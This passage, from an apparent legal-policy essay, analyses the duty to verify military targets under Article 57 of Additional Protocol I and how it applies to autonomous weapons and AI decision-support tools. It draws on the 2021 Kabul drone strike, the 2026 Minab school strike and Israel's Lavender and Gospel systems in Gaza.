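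### How much checking is enough

Whether a precaution is feasible depends on all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Under New Zealand's manual, for example, a commander is to consider what reconnaissance is available, how complete and reliable the existing information is, and how dangerous it would be to collect more. So the law allows commanders to take soldiers' safety into account, as Walzer's critics wanted, but does not give it a fixed weight.

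One version of the ICRC's draft was stricter and would have obliged attackers to ensure that they had identified their targets as military. Britain objected that this was unrealistic. Belgium distinguished between a duty to achieve a result and a duty to make an effort, and the conference chose the duty to make an effort. An attacker who checks thoroughly and is still mistaken has therefore not broken the duty. But an attacker who hits a truck without checking it may well have broken the duty, even if the truck happens to be a launcher.

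The ICRC holds that an attacker may not limit which precautions are feasible by choosing a weapon that allows few of them. If an autonomous weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, and another available weapon would leave time to stop the attack and reduce the harm, the law may require the attacker to use the other weapon.

Some doubt usually remains after checking. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and to make a similar presumption about objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. It doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. Under the 1987 commentary, attackers should seek more information even if the doubt is slight, which many lawyers consider impossible in war. Sari collects the looser standards that states have adopted. Britain applies the presumption only when the doubt is substantial,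 Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty.

These differences affect whether the staff may attack the truck. Suppose they are sixty percent sure that it carries a launch rail, and that their estimates are accurate over many such trucks. They would satisfy the Norwegian test, though four in ten of the trucks they attacked would belong to farmers. Sixty percent seems too low to count as reasonable certainty.

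The United States requires a good-faith belief that a target is lawful and rules out attacks based on "mere speculation". Being male and of military age, for instance, is not enough to make someone a target. For years the *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised it to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The remaining difference is mainly about how good that information has to be.

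Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because how certain an attacker must be depends on the military advantage at stake and the harm an error would cause. That seems sensible for a commander looking at one truck, but someone has to set an autonomous weapon's threshold before launch, and that choice then applies to every truck the weapon encounters.

### What courts have said about the standard of care

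The ICTY mostly tried people accused of deliberate crimes, so its judgments deal more with what an attacker could have believed than with how thoroughly he checked. It did recognise a general principle in *Kupreškić* that attackers must take reasonable care not to injure civilians. In *Strugar*, which concerned the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges did not consider it enough to suggest that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. As Sari describes the case, they looked for credible intelligence about the specific targets and found none. In *Dragomir Milošević*, the appeal judges similarly insisted on examining each incident rather than letting the character of a whole zone decide whether attacks within it were lawful. In the later *Karadžić* appeal, the judges asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was contributing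 to military action. A weapon that treated every moving vehicle in an area as hostile would be hard to defend under any of these judgments.

Israel's Supreme Court was more demanding in a 2006 case about targeted killings. It held that the army needs information "which has been most thoroughly verified" before it attacks a civilian for taking part in hostilities.

A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY's prosecutor concluded that commanders must set up an effective intelligence system and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. It also thought that precautions that work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate just because they fail in a few. Defenders of accurate machines could cite that remark, but the committee was advising on whether to open a criminal investigation, and its views are not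 binding.

The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission applied Article 57 in a 2004 award. In June 1998, Eritrean aircraft sent to bomb the airport at Mekele dropped cluster bombs on a neighbourhood with a school in two successive sorties. The commission didn't find that Eritrea had aimed at civilians, and it accepted that a small air force had to use inexperienced crews, but it still held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. It could not establish exactly what had gone wrong. It thought it most likely that either both aircraft had the same wrong data in their aiming computers or the second pilot had aimed at smoke from the first strike. In either case, Eritrea was responsible for an error that someone should have caught. The award suggests that a state can't excuse a failure of care by blaming a computer.

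### The dispute over human judgement

The ICRC holds that the people who plan or decide upon an attack must themselves determine whether it is lawful. States and armed groups are abstractions, so people have to apply the law on their behalf. Machines may carry out "certain technical tasks", but people must judge whether an object is a military objective in the particular context, and whether the machine's work is good enough for the attack to comply with the law.

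The ICRC's main reason is that the legal categories are hard to reduce to a formula. A civilian who steals weapons from a base keeps his protection if he is only a thief, but if he is helping the enemy, he loses it for as long as he takes part in the hostilities. A soldier laying down a rifle can look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. In an example close to the truck in the valley, the ICRC notes that a weapon meant for utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians, whereas a merchant ship is unlikely to match the signature of an enemy submarine. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that limits autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, and wants commanders to assess every strike a weapon could make when they activate it.

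Jensen reads the same article as a list of analyses that someone or something has to complete. In Jensen's view, a machine could lawfully complete them if it could one day do so as well as a person, and the right standard is the "best application possible" rather than the best that is humanly possible. Jensen draws on a 2019 speech by Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said that enhancing human control as such is not a purpose of the treaties. Ney regarded human control as a useful means of protecting civilians that "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". The United States and the ICRC differ more on this point than on doubt.

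Jensen borrows an example from Ekelhof to argue that the person who releases a weapon need not verify the target. A fighter pilot in bad weather can't see the target and relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance, without gathering intelligence or carrying out a legal analysis. Much modern bombing works this way, but in the example a targeting cell with a lawyer had reviewed that specific target before the pilot took off. Nobody has reviewed the particular flatbed truck that a munition finds on its own.

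Jensen's claim also depends on whether autonomous weapons can apply the rules. A state may not use one that can't, and Jensen leaves it to the legal review of new weapons to find out which ones can. Jensen accepts for the sake of argument that machines lack humanlike judgement, and elsewhere concedes that choosing the less dangerous of several objectives "inherently requires judgment". The article also quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who raised a serious difficulty. The law's terms may be vague on purpose, to leave room for context and to let others challenge a commander's decision later. A learning system needs examples with precise labels, and it's unclear who could supply those labels if the rules are deliberately imprecise. A weapons review could reveal that a system had failed to learn the rule, but it wouldn't produce the missing labels.

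*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2025) offers another defence of autonomous weapons, arguing that the law mainly regulates how people use weapons. For example, a munition that mistakes bulldozers for tanks may be unlawful to use near a building site but lawful to use in a desert. Wood also holds that a machine does not attack anybody, because it only executes a process that a human started. He therefore agrees with the ICRC that the human makes the decision, but sees no need for general limits on which targets the machine may strike.

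Wood tests this with the example of an enemy command centre in a city. It usually contains five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, and he assumes that the military advantage would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and guns would kill the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone, and must use it if the alternative is the bomb.

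The comparison with the bomb is partly persuasive. Critics object that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, while the drone picks her out and shoots her. Wood replies that the commander's target is the building in both cases, but this works only if the whole raid counts as one attack on one objective. The ICRC counts each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages someone as an attack, which would make the cleaner herself a target. Lawyers haven't settled which view is right. In any case, Wood gives the attacker only two options. If an operator could watch through the drone's camera and confirm each shot, the duty to do everything feasible would seem to require it, and the cleaner would be much more likely to survive.

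Sari objects to the ICRC's position on the basis of the law of verification, arguing that selecting a target is a long process in which people and machines narrow down a set of candidates, so there is no single moment of choice that the law could reserve to a human. With the Harpy, people decide beforehand that hostile radars are military objectives, store the radars' signatures in a library and set the required level of certainty. The munition then gathers information, assesses a match and picks out one radar. Sari also imagines a more ambitious use of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with automatic target recognition, in which the bomb searches for both air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and tracks the target it chooses. It would rely on learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, and the machine would do much more of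 the verification.

In both cases the duty to verify applies to the particular object that the weapon will strike. A commander may know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object under a tarpaulin is a rocket launcher. The weapon has not yet selected an object when the commander activates it, so the commander can't complete the verification. Sari concludes that the ICRC must either call all such weapons unlawful, which it does not, or accept that machines may perform part of the legal assessment.

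The ICRC has a partial answer. If the target profile fits only enemy submarines and no other vessel in the area resembles one, checking the category is almost the same as checking each target. That is why the ICRC insists that autonomous weapons target only military objectives by nature. This answer does not work for requisitioned trucks, but the ICRC already opposes using autonomous weapons against them. The two positions therefore differ less over actual weapons than over principle, although Sari's would allow a capable enough machine to verify that a truck is a military objective.

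### Which reading the text supports

Only one clause of Article 57 specifies whom it addresses. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify targets, choose suitable means and refrain from disproportionate attacks, but it doesn't restrict the instruments they may use to meet these duties. The clauses on constant care, cancelling attacks, giving warnings and choosing between objectives don't specify who must act. The drafting history gives the ICRC's position little support, since the delegates debated military rank and not machines. Sari also argues that the pronoun in the French version is not limited to natural persons, but diplomats chose that pronoun in the 1970s, so it is weak evidence about software.

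Jensen and Sari have the better case on the wording, because nothing in Article 57 requires a human to carry out each act of verification. But the text does require that people plan or decide on attacks, and that they do everything feasible to verify the targets. Someone who relies on a machine to verify a target needs good grounds for believing that it can. The narrower part of the ICRC's position, that people must judge whether the machine's work is sufficient, is therefore well founded.

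Some lawyers argue that only a mind can apply the presumption of civilian status in case of doubt, because only a mind can doubt. Sari answers that a machine complies with the presumption if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a reasonable level. This works if the confidence score measures doubt about whether the target is civilian. A score for how closely an object resembles a flatbed truck with a long load does not measure doubt about whether the army has requisitioned the truck.

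On Sari's reading, the law still requires people to verify a target where they can feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. Armies may leave the whole task to the machine only if it can meet the required level of certainty and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

### Finding, fixing and tracking

Finding possible targets is the easiest step to delegate. Under all of these readings, a program may search hours of video for long vehicles near launch sites. As part of constant care, the people responsible must still set the search criteria and keep them up to date.

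The readings differ most over fixing. The ICRC would let a machine locate the truck, measure it and identify its model, but a person would have to decide whether it was serving as a launcher. Jensen would let the machine decide that too, if a weapons review had shown that it could. Wood would ask whether a commander who knew how often the system confused irrigation pipe with launch rails could justify using it in this valley during the harvest. On most days he probably couldn't, though he might if the farmers had left. For Sari, much depends on the time available. If the truck is driving home and an analyst has an hour, the analyst has to look. If it is about to fire and nobody can look in time, a machine may verify it alone, if the machine is good enough at telling launchers from farm trucks. The four readings would rarely lead to different results for an air-defence radar.

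All of them would also allow software to track the truck, as long as it alerts the staff when it may have lost the truck under the trees. Norway's manual requires attackers to identify a person again after losing sight of him, and the same reasoning applies to a vehicle. The ICRC would have a person check the flatbed that emerges. Jensen and Sari would let the machine repeat the check only if it was good enough to make the first one.

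## Two strikes that killed civilians: Kabul 2021 and Minab 2026

Two American strikes cast doubt on an assumption common among lawyers who debate whether a machine may identify a target, which is that a person who looked at it for long enough would get it right. In both strikes, the weapons hit what the attackers had aimed at. In Kabul in August 2021, drone crews and analysts watched a car for about eight hours and mistook an aid worker for a bomber. In Minab, in southern Iran, missiles hit a primary school in February 2026, apparently because officers relied on a record about ten years out of date.

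### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State killed thirteen American service members and about 170 Afghans at a gate of Kabul airport, where crowds were trying to join the evacuation. American intelligence expected another attack and had reports that the group would use a white Toyota Corolla. It also suspected the group of using a particular house. These reports served as the search criteria for the find step, but Corollas are among the most common cars in Kabul, and many are white.

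On the morning of 29 August, US forces watching the suspected house saw a white Corolla there. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who had worked for years for Nutrition and Education International, a California-based aid organisation. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, later said that as many as six drones had followed the car. The New York Times reconstructed Ahmadi's day from interviews and the aid organisation's security camera footage, and found that he had been running errands.

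| What Ahmadi did | How the watchers read it | Step at which the error entered |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped in the area of the suspected house, apparently to collect his director's laptop | Contact with the group's planners, and a bag that might hold explosives | Find and fix |
| Drove colleagues around the city, with several stops | An erratic route meant to shake off surveillance | Track |
| Filled plastic containers with water to take home | Careful loading of explosives | Track, while refining the identification |
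| Pulled into the courtyard of his home, where children came out to meet him | A car that they could hit without killing civilians | Target and engage |
| Nothing, since he was dead, though a gas cylinder may have caught fire | A second explosion, which proved that the car held a bomb | Assess |

Shortly before 5 p.m., a drone fired one Hellfire missile into the courtyard. It killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The commander had concluded with "reasonable certainty" that no civilians would die. France and Spain use the same phrase for their legal standard of doubt.

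Tracking is meant to correct mistakes as well as keep the target in sight. The drones tracked the car very well, following it across a crowded city for most of a day. But it was never the car in the intelligence reports, and the footage of Ahmadi couldn't connect him to the plot.

Some of the evidence from that day was in his favour. He and his colleagues visited a police station that the Taliban had taken over, to ask permission to hand out food to displaced people in a park. The Taliban and Islamic State were enemies, so it would have been strange for an Islamic State bomber to go there. Someone watching through a camera from above could see the men enter, but may not have known who held the building or why they had gone in. Somebody had to ask what evidence would point to an innocent explanation and then look for it.

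The assess step also went wrong. Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called it a "righteous strike", and officials cited a second explosion as evidence of a bomb. Reporters who examined the courtyard found no sign of a large second blast. The military later thought a gas cylinder was the most likely cause of the fire. On 17 September, a week after the Times published its reconstruction, McKenzie acknowledged that the strike had been a mistake.

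### What the inspector general found

The Pentagon asked Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, to review the strike. Said, who had taken no part in it, interviewed 29 people, most of them directly involved. In November 2021 he attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He found no violation of the law of war.

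Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out evidence for what one already believes and to read ambiguous evidence as support for it. It differs from automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output without enough checking. In Kabul, people made the mistake without relying on a machine's advice.

Some invented numbers show how expecting a bomber can turn weak evidence into a strong case. Suppose that, after the stop at the suspected house, the chance that the Corolla carried a bomber was one in a hundred. The watchers then saw three ambiguous things: a bag, a winding route and the loading of containers. A bomber might be 1.5 times as likely as an aid worker to do each of these. If the acts are independent, they multiply the odds by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, which raises the chance to a little over three percent. Now suppose that analysts who expect a bomber treat each act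 as ten times as likely to come from one. The same three acts then multiply the odds by a thousand, which raises the chance to about 91 percent. The analysts' readings of the acts may not be independent either, because an analyst who has decided that the bag holds explosives will see the containers differently.

This is why more surveillance didn't help much. The watchers fitted eight hours of video to their theory, and by the afternoon the whole day's behaviour seemed suspicious to them. Said accepted that the people involved sincerely believed they were stopping an imminent attack. He also thought that the original intelligence about a white Corolla was sound, but that the team had followed the wrong one. The morning after the strike, militants did fire rockets at the airport from a Corolla.

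The breakdown in communication mattered most at the end, when human observers could tell that there were children in the courtyard but the information didn't reach the person who could stop the attack in time. The video showed a child about two minutes before the launch. Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time but visible to someone looking for one. CNN reported that the CIA had also warned of civilians at the site, possibly including children, but only seconds before impact, when the missile was already in the air.

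Said recommended that strike teams have procedures to challenge their own reading of events, share what each part of the team sees, and review the checks they make for civilians just before firing. Challenging the team's reading usually means giving someone the job of arguing that the target is innocent.

His finding that nobody broke the law is harder to assess. The law allows for the circumstances, and the people at the airport were in real danger. A commander who let a real bomb drive away might have been responsible for another massacre. But the team had been following this car since the morning, so it had hours to assign someone to argue that the car was not a threat, and having one analyst look only for children would have required almost no extra resources. The failure looks like negligence on Schwenkenbecher's scale, since reasonable inquiries would have shown who was in the courtyard.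 Steven Kwon, who ran the aid organisation, called the review inadequate. The Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin, decided that December not to punish anyone.

### The school in Minab

The attack on the school came on Saturday, 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Saturday is a school day in Iran. The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a naval complex of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

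Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian deaths in war, has collected accounts of the morning. The staff heard that war had begun and started telephoning parents, asking them to collect their children. The first missile struck between about 11:15 and 11:30, which according to many of the parents was half an hour or less after the first call. One teacher was standing in the yard with her preschoolers. After the first explosion, staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room for safety, and a second missile hit that part of the building.

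The reported death toll has changed as people identified bodies. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. In April the local prosecutor revised this to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door, and an unborn child. Airwars has matched at least 157 of the dead to names and counts 123 of them as children, none older than thirteen. The two lists agree closely enough to establish the scale of the deaths.

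There is strong evidence that American missiles did this, although Washington has not formally accepted responsibility. Footage located by the research group Bellingcat shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval complex, with smoke already rising from the direction of the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Reuters first reported that an early US military inquiry also found American forces probably responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American operations in the region as head of US Central Command, has said only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

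The pattern of damage counts against the possibility that a missile aimed at the base had missed. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026), published four days after the attack, found signs of a precision strike on several buildings in and around the complex. In September, a fact-finding mission of independent experts, which the UN Human Rights Council had set up in 2022 to investigate abuses in Iran, reached a firmer conclusion. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which means that someone had put it on a list of targets.

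### A record that nobody corrected

The school building had once belonged to the base. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that a wall separated the building from the base by mid-2015, according to satellite images, and that murals were visible on its outer walls by 2018. The school's website had dozens of photographs of pupils. So the record was probably wrong for more than ten years about whether the building belonged to the base, and for about eight years it omitted visible signs of a school.

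The New York Times reported in March, citing people briefed on the military's preliminary findings, that Central Command officers had drawn up the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. If the report is right, at least two organisations had the chance to catch the mistake. The agency should have kept the data up to date, and Central Command should have checked it before turning it into an aim point.

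Target vetting and validation are supposed to catch this kind of mistake. Planners can study a fixed building beside a naval base months ahead. The error therefore entered when somebody misidentified the building, and later checks missed it. Lubin's example of a target file that still lists a weapons store after the building has become a kindergarten is very close to what seems to have happened here.

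US military personnel may also have ignored warnings about old entries in the database, according to a July CNN report cited by Sgourdou (2026) in HuffPost Greece. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites another CNN report that the Pentagon delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. A separate inquiry had begun in March and its investigators had interviewed service members, but the Pentagon had not released the results. More than 120 days after the attack, AP (2026) reported that there was still no final accounting, and nothing official had appeared by late September.

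The UN mission called the strike a war crime. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission considered the school a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no sign of military use. The mission held that the United States had failed to update its databases or to confirm that the building was a military objective, and that it had attacked while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), on the anti-war site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission as describing this as "beyond mere negligence".

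In Schwenkenbecher's terms, the mission is accusing the attackers of recklessness. Negligence would be easy to show, but recklessness depends on what the attackers knew at the time. The warnings CNN reported would support the charge if they reached the people who approved the target. But a general warning that some entries are old is weaker evidence than a warning about this entry, and it isn't public who received either. The mission's own argument, based on the state of the databases, mostly shows that the checking was bad. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

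The White House and the State Department rejected the whole report. In their published replies, they attacked the Human Rights Council and accused Iran of crimes of its own, but offered no other explanation for the strike on the school. President Trump had said in June that nobody hit it on purpose. It may well be true that nobody wanted to kill schoolchildren, but that would not answer the charge, because due care includes finding out what a building is before striking it.

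### What is known about the part AI played

American forces used AI in the campaign, mainly Maven, Palantir's decision support software. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with its help, and 13,000 within a month. Former officials said that the AI-supported systems had largely done what their programmers intended, and that people may have been unable to keep up.

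Whether Maven had anything to do with the school is much less clear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the system recommended the school site as a target. The article also quotes retired general David Petraeus, who believes a human made the final decision. He was not in the chain of command, so this is an informed guess. Pentagon officials maintain that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a later Bloomberg article.

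These statements are compatible. If a program recommends a building and an officer approves it, the Pentagon can truthfully say that a person chose it. But the claim that a program recommended the building rests on one second-hand news report. The Pentagon has not published the findings that could confirm it, so the evidence doesn't justify calling Minab an AI strike.

Even if Maven did recommend the school, it may not have made the original mistake. Bloomberg found that American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. A program that relied on that entry would have repeated the error, and so would a person. During NATO's 1999 air campaign, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building while looking for a Yugoslav military supply agency, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake still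 listed the embassy at its old address. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, also treats Minab as an intelligence failure.

AI might have contributed less directly. If software allows a staff to strike a thousand targets in a day, commanders may approve files faster than anyone can reread them. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. An old entry could plausibly get through this way, but nobody has yet shown that this file went unread because of the pace.

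### Whether software could have prevented the errors

People misread live video in Kabul and, if the reporting is correct, didn't check a record against the actual building in Minab. Software could have helped in both cases, but it would have needed to do a different task in each.

For Kabul, the obvious candidate is a program that detects people in the video and alerts the crew when one is small enough to be a child. The inspector general found a child in footage from two minutes before launch, so the necessary information was there. The program wouldn't have been affected by the crew's theory about the driver or by fatigue after eight hours. It could have saved the family if the alert had gone straight to someone who could withhold the missile, and if even an uncertain alert had been enough to make that person wait.

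The program would not detect children sitting inside a car or standing under a roof, and a crew that took the absence of an alert as proof of an empty courtyard would be worse off than one that kept looking. The alert also comes very late. It would have spared the children but not corrected the belief that Ahmadi was a bomber, so the crew might have waited until he was alone in the car and killed him then.

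That belief would have been harder for software to correct. A program could have counted how many other white Corollas passed the suspected house that day, or how many drivers in Kabul were carrying water containers after deliveries stopped in parts of the city. These counts would have shown how weak the evidence was. But someone would have had to ask for them, and staff who ask how many innocent people behave the same way have already begun to resist their own bias.

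Minab looks like an easier case. A program could compare the date of each entry with recent satellite images and flag any building that had since gained a wall, a new entrance or a playground. It could also search public maps and websites for schools near each aim point. Within about two weeks of the strike, NPR, Al Jazeera and Reuters had established much of the building's history from satellite images and public sources. They knew which building to look at, whereas the military had thousands to consider, but computers are good at repetitive comparisons across many files.

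People could probably have done this check too. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compare one file with a recent image. A thousand files would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for fifty analysts. Even if the true figure is several times higher, a staff preparing a war over weeks can find the time, at least for buildings where an error would kill a hundred people. Lack of time can't excuse the omission here, though it might if the target were a truck about to launch a rocket.

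Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, The Yeshiva World reports. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter procedures for updating information on planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. The changes suggest that these checks were feasible, although checks built in the months after the strike were not necessarily available on the day.

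When a program flags a building as changed, a person still has to judge what the change means. Bases often put up new walls, and a building can become a school without looking different from above. If the program flags four hundred of a thousand targets, analysts will need a way to decide which to examine first, and commanders will have to accept that some targets must wait.

### How software could have repeated them faster

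The same tools could have spread both mistakes. In Kabul, the watchers treated a white Corolla, a stop at a certain house, a winding route and heavy containers as signs of a bomber. An engineer could write these signs into a program that searches the video from every drone over the city. The program would apply them consistently and might flag dozens of innocent people like Ahmadi by the evening, each with a score and a list of suspicious acts. One crew's bias would have become a search criterion, and a sceptical colleague would have had no single moment at which to object. The software-generated target lists in Gaza raise this problem on a larger scale.

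Outdated records become more dangerous when a staff attacks faster without checking better, because it can repeat a mistake several times before learning of the first. Nobody has published the real error rate, but suppose one entry in two hundred describes a building that has since changed hands. A staff that strikes ten targets a week will hit such a building about once in twenty weeks, so it has time to notice the first error and recheck the rest. At a thousand targets a day, it will hit about five on the first day, before anybody has learned about the first one. Over 13,000 targets, the expected number is 65. At any error rate, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of targets.

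Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. Someone at the agency that owns a record has to change it. If Maven flags a school and an analyst removes the school from one day's list, the old entry stays in the database, and another planner may use it to draw up coordinates a month later.

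## Gaza: lists of targets generated by software

Nobody has established whether software picked out the school in Minab. There is much more evidence that software helped to find targets in Gaza, although the Israeli military and some of its officers give very different accounts of how. The dispute centres on two decision support systems. Lavender reportedly scores people by how likely they are to be militants, while the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings to attack. In every account, a person approves the strike.

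The Israeli military needed targets quickly. About 48 hours into the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, Herzi Halevi, then head of the Israeli military, informed ministers that its aircraft had already hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it hadn't struck 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an opinion essay in +972 Magazine, cites the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth for this exchange. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, or roughly 430 a day. The total was more than twice that of the 51-day war of 2014.

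### How a name reportedly gets onto the list

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. Human Rights Watch (2024) added technical detail from a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, and a presentation by the unit's head of AI. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool in the presentation was either Lavender or a system with the same underlying technology.

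The process starts with people whom the military already considers militants. Software searches surveillance data for characteristics they share, then looks for the same characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Lavender combines these characteristics into a rating from 1 to 100 for each person. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often may raise the rating. Officers set a threshold, and everyone rated above it becomes a possible target. In the first weeks of the war, the system reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people.

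Engineers call this method positive unlabeled learning. They have examples of suspected militants but no matching set of confirmed civilians, so the training data alone can't show how often the software wrongly marks a civilian as a militant. To find out, someone has to use other means to investigate a sample of the people it marks. The examples may also be wrong. Fortune (2024) relays the investigation's claim that they included civil defence workers, but cautions that outsiders can't verify the sources' accounts. If engineers label rescue workers as militants, the software will learn to mark people who live like rescue workers.

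An officer then reviewed the name. One of Abraham's sources normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that it was a man, because the armed groups had no known female operatives. Officers didn't have to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had chosen someone. They knew that the software made what the army regarded as errors in about ten percent of cases, and that it sometimes marked people with only a loose link to militants, or none.

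A second program, called Where's Daddy?, tracked men marked as targets and alerted operators when one of them entered his family's home. According to the officers, the army usually attacked at night, when the whole family was there, because the men were easier to find at home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, and many more for a senior one. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper that summarised the investigation, quotes an officer on a strike against a battalion commander in December 2023: "we knew that we would kill over 100 civilians".

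The Gospel does similar work for buildings. RUSI, a British defence research institute, describes a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts that combines drone footage, intercepted communications, open-source information and data on people's movements. The Gospel reportedly uses this material to generate possible targets much faster than analysts could. According to media reports cited by Human Rights Watch, the targets include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Current and former intelligence analysts described the last group as civilian structures that the army attacked to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. If that is accurate, and the buildings had no military use, the people who chose the category would already have broken the rule of distinction, and more accurate software would only have helped the army attack such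 buildings more efficiently.

Before a strike, staff must also estimate how many civilians are nearby. Another system tracked more than a million phones to show how many residents had left each of 620 blocks of Gaza. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the military had posted online, apparently by mistake. The data resembled this system's, and its population figures matched a census about ten years old. Human Rights Watch couldn't confirm how the military used the figures. If the military's estimates of civilian harm started from that census, they were out of date in much the same way as the record behind the Minab strike, and the army had just ordered more than a million people to leave their homes.

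### The Israeli military's account

The military rejects most of this. In a public statement last updated on 19 October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) calls it completely false that AI selects targets autonomously or that the army uses these tools to strike unlawfully. According to the IDF, a trained analyst always identifies the target, under a procedure that binds every intelligence officer. The procedure uses the legal definition of a military objective and also covers members of organised armed groups, such as Hamas's military wing. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's work. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after hearing from other professionals, and must weigh the military advantage against the civilian harm for each strike, not for a category of strikes.

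On this account, the Gospel only suggests objects for an analyst to consider. The analyst independently examines the sources behind the suggestion and consults others where relevant. Lavender is a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and an entry in it is not enough to make anyone a target. The IDF told the Guardian that it is "not a system, but simply a database". The IDF forbids analysts to rely on either tool alone, however accurate it is, and believes that both reduce errors by giving analysts more of the relevant intelligence. It points out that Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides them among civilians, so analysts have vast amounts of information to sort. It also rejects outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

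If analysts work in this way, it is hard to argue that using the tools breaches the duty to verify. Even the ICRC's strict reading of Article 57 would allow a program to identify possible targets, as long as an analyst then examines them.

### What the evidence supports

The IDF describes what its rules require, and the officers describe what they say people did, so both accounts could be right if staff under pressure ignored the rules. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the accounts partly consistent. In both, software gathers the data first, but they differ over whether anyone does real analysis afterwards.

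The IDF told the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. This part of its denial is difficult to accept, because in February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200 publicly described a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. The army may have stopped using the tool, or may mean something narrow by "identifies". The military's own earlier statements also weaken the denial. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that in December 2023 the military said it was using AI to select many targets in real time, and credited the Gospel with reducing civilian casualties.

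The claims about hasty review are less certain because they depend on anonymous testimony, and the figure of 20 seconds comes from a single officer. More testimony appeared in September 2026 in the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film, a Guardian production, draws on testimony from 24 anonymous members of the military and intelligence services. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), go further in *‘NAZA’* than the 2024 investigation did and call the killing of civilians calculated and intentional. The film has more witnesses than the investigation, which had six, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the same journalist worked on both and the film also uses the earlier reporting.

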